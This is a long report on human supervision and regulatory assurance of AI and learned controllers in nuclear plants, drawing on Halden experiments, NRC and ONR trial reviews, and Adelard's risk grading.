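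Human-factors researchers usually call automation transparent when its displays show people what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Some engineers use the word in the opposite sense, for automation that works so smoothly that nobody notices it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that its designers deliberately hid from pilots. The function worked as they intended, but it became uncontrollable when it received unreliable sensor data, and two aircraft crashed.

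### Three experiments at Halden

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, has tested transparent displays on simulators of a whole nuclear plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three such experiments with licensed operating crews. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) includes them in a review of 17 studies.

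| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices on individual components | A program that carried out procedures for the whole plant |
| What the displays added | Automatic activity shown beside each component, displays for individual controllers, spoken and visual messages | Separate displays of the program's current step, past actions, next actions and alerts |
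| Performance | Faster responses to upsets, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No difference in goals achieved; fewer deviations detected and fewer checks made |
| Awareness of the plant | No change in the first, better in the second | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe what appear to be the first two experiments, in which the automation itself malfunctioned in two different ways. They found no clear benefit from explicit feedback in the first experiment and concluded that the displays needed specific changes, but they found a clear benefit in the second.

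The content of the messages may explain part of the difference. Messages in the first experiment identified the failed equipment. Some messages in the second also included the reason, and operators who received these reported better awareness. A boron controller's message, for example, could read "dilution stopped because two temperature sensors disagree" instead of just "dilution stopped". However, the operators rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues caution that such ratings may measure confidence instead.

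### When the automation runs the whole plant

The third experiment most closely resembles a plant under a learned controller. It appears to be Halden's 2009 experiment, which a summary from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2010) describes in more detail. Nine crews of three operators each worked through eight scenarios of up to 35 minutes, in which the program took the plant from a cold start to 50% power. Each scenario had an easy period followed by a difficult one.

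Process experts wrote an ideal response to each scenario in advance and scored the crews against it. In one scenario, operators earned one point for having a filter changed and two if they also asked maintenance to clean it. To measure awareness, the team asked operators whether a quantity such as the feedwater flow had recently risen, fallen or stayed the same, then compared their answers with an expert's.

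*Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) reproduces Jamieson's slides on the displays. One display showed the program's planned activities and the details of its current step, and another divided the start-up procedure into sectors. When the program encountered a problem, it paused, held the plant steady and waited for an operator to press "Continue". Operators liked the design and trusted the automation more with the displays, but they found the program's strategy unclear when it paused, and they wanted more control over it.

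More trust combined with poorer detection is worrying in a supervisor. The operators may have checked less because they trusted the program more, or the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The results do not show which. If the displays were the cause, that would be a reason to put information about a learned controller next to the valves and rods it moves, as in the first two experiments.

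The 2009 experiment also tested a smaller staff, with three operators running two plants instead of one. Their task performance fell, especially in the difficult periods, but with the transparent displays they were more aware of what the plant was doing than crews with the usual staffing. That result was borderline (p = 0.051), but it suggests that awareness can improve while performance falls. The Halden team thought that overloaded operators might have kept track of the plant but done less to diagnose and fix faults. Crews also pointed out that an assistant who joined during a disturbance did not know its history and needed time to catch up. A specialist called in to help with several remote microreactors would have the same problem.

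### Does automation dull the operator?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine performance but make people worse at handling its failures. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues cite their own analysis of 18 studies, in which more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with lower awareness and poorer performance after a failure. Few of the studies used real operators in realistic settings.

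In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) searched data from the 2009 Halden experiment for moments when operators had lost touch with the plant. They flagged 17 of 144 observations (a total that matches nine crews in two periods of eight scenarios) as probable cases. After an expert review of these cases, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

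They also reanalysed two experiments from 2002 on computerised procedures with different degrees of automation. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. In the second, awareness improved with more automation, while task performance and response times did not change. In their own ratings, however, the operators did report the loss of involvement that the lumberjack effect predicts.

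Wickens and colleagues object that the second experiment was not a proper test. The fault was a relief valve that failed to close, and the procedure system kept working correctly. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant variables were important, not their values, so an operator could score well without knowing whether the valve was open. They also doubt that eight crews per condition were enough to detect a difference.

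The objection about the valve matters most for a learned controller, because a supervisor's hardest job would be to notice that the controller itself was wrong. Good performance with a working assistant is weak evidence that a supervisor would notice. The experiments that Britt and colleagues describe are more relevant because the automation did malfunction. They suggest that good feedback helps, but they do not show that operators catch every malfunction.

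### Explanations and bad advice

Most recent experiments on automated advice come from other fields, often the control of uncrewed military vehicles. A common model of transparency adds information in three levels: what the automation proposes, why, and what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the leading version of this model and found that performance improved in only some of them. They thought it was too early to treat the model as validated.

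The wider evidence is more favourable overall. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis in which transparency made people working with automation much more accurate and more aware of the situation, but also more dependent on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, although in some studies it made them less accurate by biasing them towards agreement.

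Accuracy and over-reliance can rise together when most of the advice is good. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85 of 95 | 94 of 95 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Correct decisions | 88 | 95 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 2 | 4 |

In this invented example, explanations improve overall accuracy but double the number of bad recommendations that operators accept. A reactor safety case depends mainly on that number, shown in the last row, so a developer who reports only overall accuracy leaves out the most important result.

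Written explanations appear particularly risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe a plausible explanation in ordinary language without closely checking its facts or logic. It proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a doubtful reader will examine them more critically. A language-model agent that fluently explains every routine action would give operators explanations even when their trust is already high.

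Other kinds of information have had mixed effects. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no such improvement from telling people how confident the automation was. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. That result weighs against having operators judge from the additional information alone.

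Slides published by the NRC describe a test of computerised procedures for nuclear control rooms in which the system sometimes misreported whether a plant condition had been met. Operators without licences, working at a training centre, noticed when the system wrongly reported that a condition had not been met, but missed the error when it wrongly reported that one had. In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew did not make this mistake. They checked everything, as their plant's rules required and as they had been trained to do. Training and working habits may therefore protect against bad advice at least as well as better explanations do, though checking every step adds to the crew's workload.

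### How much time an operator has

To take over successfully, an operator has to notice the problem, understand it and act, and the plant then has to respond, all before it reaches a limit. The time available varies enormously. Van de Merwe and colleagues record whether transparency made responses faster or slower, but this does not show whether they were fast enough for a particular reactor event.

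| Event | Time available |
|---|---|
| Power rises by 1% of full power per second, from 100% to a trip setpoint of 109% | 9 seconds |
| Power rises by 5% per minute over the same range | Just under 2 minutes |
| A boron controller issues its next command | 10 minutes |
| Xenon reaches its peak after a shutdown | 8 or 9 hours |

The protection system has to handle the first of these, because nobody should count on a person to do it. In slower events, noticing may take most of the time. Suppose the axial offset is one point from its limit and drifting towards it by 0.1 points a minute, which leaves ten minutes. If the operator takes four minutes to notice, three to diagnose the cause and one to act, and the boron needs five minutes to work, the total is 13 minutes and the offset breaches the limit. An alarm that removes the first four minutes cuts the total to nine, so the operator succeeds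 with one minute to spare.

The Halden program effectively gave such an alarm by pausing when it met a problem. A learned controller with a drifting sensor would keep issuing plausible commands. Takeover times measured with automation that signals its own problems would therefore underestimate how long operators take to step in after this kind of failure.

Skill is harder to measure than response time because it may fade over years. Bye asks whether operators can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never done the work by hand can review it. Some of the nuclear research relies on interviews. For *Levels of Automation and User Control* (2008), researchers interviewed seven turbine operators from Sweden's Oskarshamn 3 plant about their use of an automatic turbine system. Interviews can identify skills that operators worry about losing, but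 measuring any loss would take repeated tests of the same people over several years.

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them alert. This would be safer on a training simulator than in a working plant, where the bad advice would add a hazard. Regular simulator sessions without the controller would be a more conventional way to preserve manual skills.

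### Small samples and expected failures

Students or other non-experts took part in 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, and only one of the 17 was nuclear. This matters because, in the computerised-procedure tests, the unlicensed operators missed errors that the plant crew caught. Licensed operators are hard to recruit, however. The NRC has run three large experiments to develop a method that uses novices, and its research also includes formerly licensed operators.

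Even real crews provide limited evidence when there are only a few of them. If all nine Halden crews had caught a particular controller fault, up to 28% of similar crews could still miss it, according to the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 crews, all catching the fault. Having each crew repeat the test would not solve the problem, because a crew that has caught a fault once knows what to look for.

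Short sessions also make operators more alert than they would be at work. Operators who enter a simulator for 35 minutes expect something to go wrong. If operators had to take over from a learned controller once a year in a plant with five crews, each crew would have to do so about once every five years, probably during an uneventful shift. A more realistic test would hide a single fault in many hours of normal operation, but it would use a lot of simulator time for each result.

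Halden's current work deals more directly with the type of failure than with the length of the session. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes planned experiments in which individual operators supervise a simulated small modular reactor. The automation will mask faults in the plant, pursue its goals without detecting that equipment has failed, or work against another automatic system. The team also plans to test ways of helping operators cope. Because the operators work alone, the experiments will not include a colleague who might notice the fault first.

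## What regulators learned from trial reviews of AI systems

To license a learned controller, a regulator would have to judge proofs, test counts, safety filters, decision records and operator experiments together. Since 2023, regulators have practised reviewing real and proposed AI systems in exercises with no legal force. None of these systems controlled a reactor. Their tasks were finding faults in a sodium loop, inspecting welds, characterising nuclear waste, monitoring plants and moving a robot's arms. The exercises are therefore better evidence of how a review would work than of whether a reactor controller would pass one.

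### A mock licensing review in the United States

The NRC's gap study covered the agency's rules and guides, not a particular AI system. To see what an actual application would involve, Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock one, and Sandia National Laboratories developed a method for evaluating it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise, in which NRC staff also took part.

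The AI system was PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults. It monitored the sodium purification system at Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), a test facility for reactors that use liquid sodium as coolant. Impurities in sodium can corrode metal and block narrow passages, so a device called a cold trap cools the sodium until they crystallise out. PRO-AID works in three steps:

1. Engineers fit a physical model of the purification system to past data and calculate the uncertainty of the model and the sensors.
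2. The program compares the model's predictions with live measurements and treats a divergence as a symptom of a fault.
3. It combines the symptoms with a prior probability for each fault and ranks the possible faults in components and sensors.

According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing*, PRO-AID was tested successfully at METL and can detect biased sensors and cooling failures early. It is easier to review than a neural network because engineers can check its physical model against known equations.

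The reviewers' first task was to decide whether the application was ready for review. Sandia's method uses five criteria, each with four levels.

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence, tested on a broad benchmark | Medium confidence, tested on the specific task | High confidence, tested on the end user, with strong measures of uncertainty |
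| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration, with results passed on to users | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a rough idea of how it works | Users have a useful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Unknown | Developers know of weaknesses and have basic safeguards | Developers have measured the weaknesses and have broad safeguards | Confidential, with high confidence in its integrity |
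| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Adapts to the user and the task |

On this scale, the Framatome load-following networks would probably reach level 3 for performance, because the team tested them on the specific task, but only level 1 or 2 for transparency. The scale comes from a general scheme for rating AI systems, and some of its top levels do not suit a control room. For example, an interface that adapts to each user could confuse an operator who takes over during a disturbance. The slides include no pass mark and no scores for PRO-AID.

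The safety evaluation then used the same five headings to ask what could go wrong in the plant. Under usability, for example, reviewers considered whether people might misread the program's output or trust it too much. Vilim and colleagues stress that the most accurate model may not produce the safest system. The reviewers sent back requests for more information on these subjects:

| Subject | Questions |
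|---|---|
| Method | How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing? How well does the program perform on the test data? How did they verify the physics-based parts? |
| Behaviour | How does accuracy vary with each input? What happens if the plant removes a faulty sensor? |
| Deployment and operation | How accurate must the program be before deployment? How can anyone check its uncertainty estimates? How should the plant set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities? When does the program need recalibrating? How does it fit into maintenance procedures? What is the logic for declaring a sensor faulty? |

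Most of the questions concern deployment. The slides conclude that developers should think carefully about deployment during research and that safety reviewers should pay close attention to it.

The program's diagnosis can depend on the prior probabilities it uses. Suppose a low temperature reading could come from a drifting sensor or a blocked cold trap. A drifting sensor would produce that reading half the time, and a blockage 90% of the time. If drift has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and a blockage 1 in 1,000, the program gives an 85% chance that the sensor is at fault. If both have a prior of 1 in 100, it gives a 64% chance that the trap is blocked. Technicians would start work on different equipment in the two cases, even though the measurements and the physics are the same.

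Vilim and colleagues also list, as future work, deriving the accuracy an AI system needs from its effect on plant safety. Suppose cold-trap faults occur once every ten years, and the plant can tolerate an undetected one once every 1,000 years. If the AI system is the only check, it must detect 99% of faults. If a regular sodium sample would catch nine out of ten of the faults the system misses, 90% is enough. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether 95% accuracy is good enough unless the developer also describes the rest of the plant.

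The NRC has since explored a similar idea for condition monitoring in general. In a February 2026 report, it examined a graded approach in which the amount of scrutiny depends on the equipment's importance to risk, what the monitoring does, the consequences of a failure and how proven the technology is. A program that only describes a pump's condition would presumably need less scrutiny than one that predicts how long the pump will last.

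Vilim and colleagues expected to publish the full report on the mock review in early 2026. The NRC planned to issue it as a research information letter, and the March symposium included a session on the draft. As of late August, the report was not on the NRC's list for the year, *Research Information Letters* (2026). Developers therefore have the reviewers' questions but no published example of answers that satisfied the reviewers.

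### Britain's 2023 trial

British regulators call their exercises regulatory sandboxes. Companies and regulators discuss a proposed technology in detail, but the regulators make no licensing decision. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* reports on the 2023 pilot, which the two agencies describe as the nuclear industry's first anywhere in the world. It covered two proposals:

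- An AI system would help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, currently have about a 90% chance of detecting a defect.
- An AI system would help robot arms process highly radioactive material in a glovebox, a sealed container that people normally reach into through built-in gloves. Either a person would move the arms while the AI pushed back against dangerous movements, or the arms would work on their own under remote supervision.

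The participants did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. Where a failure would have serious consequences, they recommended assuming a failure probability of 1. For the glovebox, the straightforward solution was to build a container that could withstand the greatest force a faulty arm could exert. The claim that the arm cannot break the container then depends on the strength of the walls, whatever the AI does.

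A load-following controller has no equivalent of a strong wall. If it issued a bad command every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year, and the safety filter wrongly passed one in 10,000, about five bad commands a year would reach the plant. If each one pushed the axial offset out of its band, the control system would fail about 50 times as often as British guidance typically allows. Assuming that the controller constantly fails is a reasonable way to test whether the protection system can keep the fuel safe, but it is too harsh a test for a claim about good control, which needs some evidence that the controller usually works.

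Participants wanted developers to lock the AI's algorithm and control any changes to it. They thought continuously learning systems could be useful as aids with no safety role, but probably could not be justified in safety operations. Adelard also considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every change a learning system might make is safe. Winther and Fredriksen, by contrast, would allow continued learning if an independent safety function is in place.

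When an AI system moves to a new phase of operation, participants would assume that its old training data are inadequate until someone shows otherwise. For a reactor, the licensee would have to show after each refuelling that the old data are still adequate.

The group wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust" towards the AI, but expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. That could be dangerous in a control room, because an operator with ten minutes to correct the axial offset could lose some of that time working out how to defend overruling the AI.

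### Welds and waste

In the second British exercise, described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the regulators wanted to move towards AI with more autonomy and more serious consequences of failure. The project ran for seven months, until the end of March 2026. All the systems used fixed models trained on labelled examples.

| Task | What the AI would do | Target | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
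| Inspecting welds | Find defects in X-ray-type images and decide which need action | Detect 90% of defects that need action, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews those images and samples the ones the AI has cleared |
| Measuring sludge | Estimate how runny radioactive sludge is from video of falling drops | Be right about at least two drops in each set of three | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the container |
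| Sorting waste | Recognise particular items by sight | Work faster while keeping the manual process's record of no items sent to the wrong category | A gamma detector checks each identified item |

The weld target matches the current industry standard. Under the zero-failure formula, a developer could meet it with 29 images of independent defects if the AI found every one, or with 46 if it missed one. Even that many real images may be hard to collect, because well-made welds have few defects. ONR suggests considering whether artificial images or data from other applications could help.

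An AI that just met the target would still miss one serious defect in ten. If a radiographer checked 5% of the cleared images, each missed defect would have only a 5% chance of being among them. Sampling can show that the AI is getting worse, but it can't replace other checks on individual welds. The developers trained and tested their models only on images that contained defects, so the tests can't show how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. This matters because false alarms cause rework.

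The sludge target doesn't specify how often the AI may fall short. If the AI judged each drop correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, about one set in ten would contain at least two mistakes. For sorting, current models detect about 80% of the items, far below the manual record.

ONR found no fundamental conflict between the proposed approaches and Britain's rules. This is encouraging, but it is not a formal regulatory position. Some of the AI systems also had such small roles that later steps would partly make up for their failures. Whether a finished system is acceptable will depend on its detailed design.

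Several of the other findings would apply directly to a reactor controller. Each developer will probably have to define its own set of evidence for now. The licensee remains legally responsible even when a contractor supplies the AI, so it needs to settle access to training data and test results before the contractor's intellectual property becomes an obstacle. ONR also says that only some changes require complete revalidation, and that a licensee needs a way to decide which ones do. That decision will be difficult for a retrained network.

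ONR sees value in starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. A load-following controller might begin with small power changes and a narrow axial offset band, then operate with fewer alarms or checks only in the range where it had already run well.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators and industry together in an exercise called RegLab, which first examined AI for real-time monitoring. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants wanted to preserve defence in depth and address the difficulty of explaining AI. They suggested independent data verification, records that let auditors trace the data, and tight limits to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on.

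Such limits would share the weakness of Adelard's environment monitors, which can miss unusual combinations of normal readings.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Both British exercises used mock safety cases made of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone could show to be false, such as "this network breaks its limit in fewer than 0.3% of runs". The evidence might be 1,000 clean simulated runs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would say that a network that didn't meet the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every run, that the runs match the operating profile, and that the simulator matches the plant. If the simulator turns out to be wrong, the argument fails and the 1,000 runs no longer support the claim, even though their results are genuine.

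The exercises divided the case into three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will keep meeting them. The 2023 version also needed a supporting claim that any system meeting the requirements is acceptably safe. Without that claim, a system could meet every requirement and still be unsafe because the requirements were badly chosen.

A short case for load-following could use the same structure. Suppose a network proposes boron commands at one plant, a filter checks them, a conventional optimiser serves as the backup, and the protection system is separate. The top claim is that, between 50% and 100% power, the axial offset leaves its band at most once in ten years, and no failure of the AI can damage the fuel.

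| Claim | Evidence needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The requirements are sufficiently defined** | | |
| 1a. Staying in the band keeps the plant within the starting conditions of its accident analysis | The accident analysis and technical specifications | Available for a licensed plant |
| 1b. The operating profile covers the demand and xenon conditions the plant will meet | Grid forecasts and plant records | Partial: most plants have few records of load-following |
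| **2. The system meets them initially** | | |
| 2a. The protection system can handle the AI's worst commands | Accident analysis of control malfunctions | Mostly available, because this AI commands only boron |
| 2b. The offset leaves its band at most once in ten years | Counted simulated runs | Available, but the Framatome results imply a breach every three to five years |
| 2c. The simulator is close enough to the plant | Measurements from the plant during load-following | **None published for the Framatome model** |
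| 2d. The filter and backup always have a safe action left | A mathematical proof | **None for the 22-variable model** |
| 2e. Operators notice unannounced failures in time | Experiments with licensed crews supervising a learned controller | **None:** the Halden experiments used conventional automation |
| **3. The system will go on meeting them** | | |
| 3a. The plant runs the version that reviewers assessed | Digital fingerprints and decision records | The methods are available |
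| 3b. The results still hold after refuelling | New tests using data from the new core | **None** |
| 3c. Investigators can find the cause of a bad command | Replay, and explanations tested on this controller | Partial: replay is feasible, but explanations of individual commands are untested |

The table also shows which gaps matter most. More simulated runs would make the figure for claim 2b more precise but would not fill the gap in claim 2c. Claim 2a needs no evidence about the network, so a regulator could accept the fuel-damage part of the top claim and reject the axial-offset part.

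The developer could also weaken the claim. Existing tests might support a claim of at most one breach every two years, if the simulator is accurate and the installed network performs as well as those tested. The licensee would then have to show that the plant's accident analysis can tolerate that many breaches. This may be easier than developing a better network.

### How Adelard grades the risk

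In its 2026 route map for ONR, Adelard grades the risk of AI in control and instrumentation systems in two ways, one of which depends on how much the AI may do by itself.

| Autonomy | Informs people | Advises people | Has limited control | Is fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These grades are relative, and an AI adviser could still be very dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision. Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods on AI with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy.

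The other grading combines the consequences of a failure with the chance that someone or something will notice it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard counts a failure as undetectable if ordinary monitors would miss it, for example because the output is wrong but plausible. A load-following controller misled by a drifting sensor could easily fail this way. If its effect on safety is minor, it belongs in the medium category. A second, independent sensor that exposed the error could move it to the low category.

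The table leaves out how often failures occur, because Adelard thinks an AI system's failure rate may be too hard to determine. That makes the "low" grades in the left-hand column less reassuring, since Adelard notes that a non-safety system can add risk by failing often.

### Four stages of deployment

Adelard proposes introducing AI in stages, starting with simple, less critical systems, while research on all the stages proceeds in parallel.

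| Stage | Example | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance, sorting alarms, answering questions | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| 2. Some safety risk, which the wider system can contain | AI with limited control behind hard limits | Monitors can detect failures and intervene successfully |
| 3. Some safety risk, which is difficult to contain | A neural network whose decisions a decision tree can veto | The consequences are tolerable, for example because the plant has a safe state |
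| 4. Safety-critical but tightly constrained | AI that cannot act without effective human supervision | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the constraints leave the AI useful |

Load-following belongs to stage 2 if the filter can recognise every plan that would eventually push the axial offset out of its band. If the filter does not look far enough ahead, as is probably true of the Framatome check, load-following belongs to stage 3. Tripping the reactor puts it in a safe state, but frequent trips would remove much of the reason for automated load-following.

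Adelard also includes an AI trip function with a conventional backup among its stage 2 examples. That is a surprisingly early stage for learned software to take on a protective role. The backup could shut down the reactor if the AI failed to, but the AI would still need to be reliable enough to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

The route map has a separate timetable for research and regulation. In Phase 1, which lasts one or two years, researchers identify the gaps. In Phase 2, at one to five years, regulators accept the first AI components for undemanding uses. Phase 3, at three to ten years, includes systems that developers could justify using in control rooms. Adelard, which drew up the original route map in 2021, judged in March 2026 that the nuclear industry was "still in the early stages of Phase 1". The timetable depends on the industry's interest in AI as well as on research, so the delay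 alone does not show that the technical problems are insoluble.

### Two statements from the British regulator

In its 2026 sandbox report, ONR says that research has so far "been unable to identify suitable ways to assure safety and security" where an AI failure would have significant consequences. But ONR also sees signs that suitable safety and architectural design may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety for systems containing AI "in some applications".

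The statements are compatible if the first is about cases where safety depends on the AI and the second is about systems designed so that it does not. In the glovebox example, a bad movement by the AI could make an ordinary container leak, and nobody can say how likely such a movement is. Nobody needs to know that likelihood if the container is strong enough to withstand the movement.

ONR does not say which applications it means. In load-following, the protection system already provides much of the protection that the container would give the fuel. The axial offset has no comparable barrier until someone can prove that the filter and backup will always have a safe action available.
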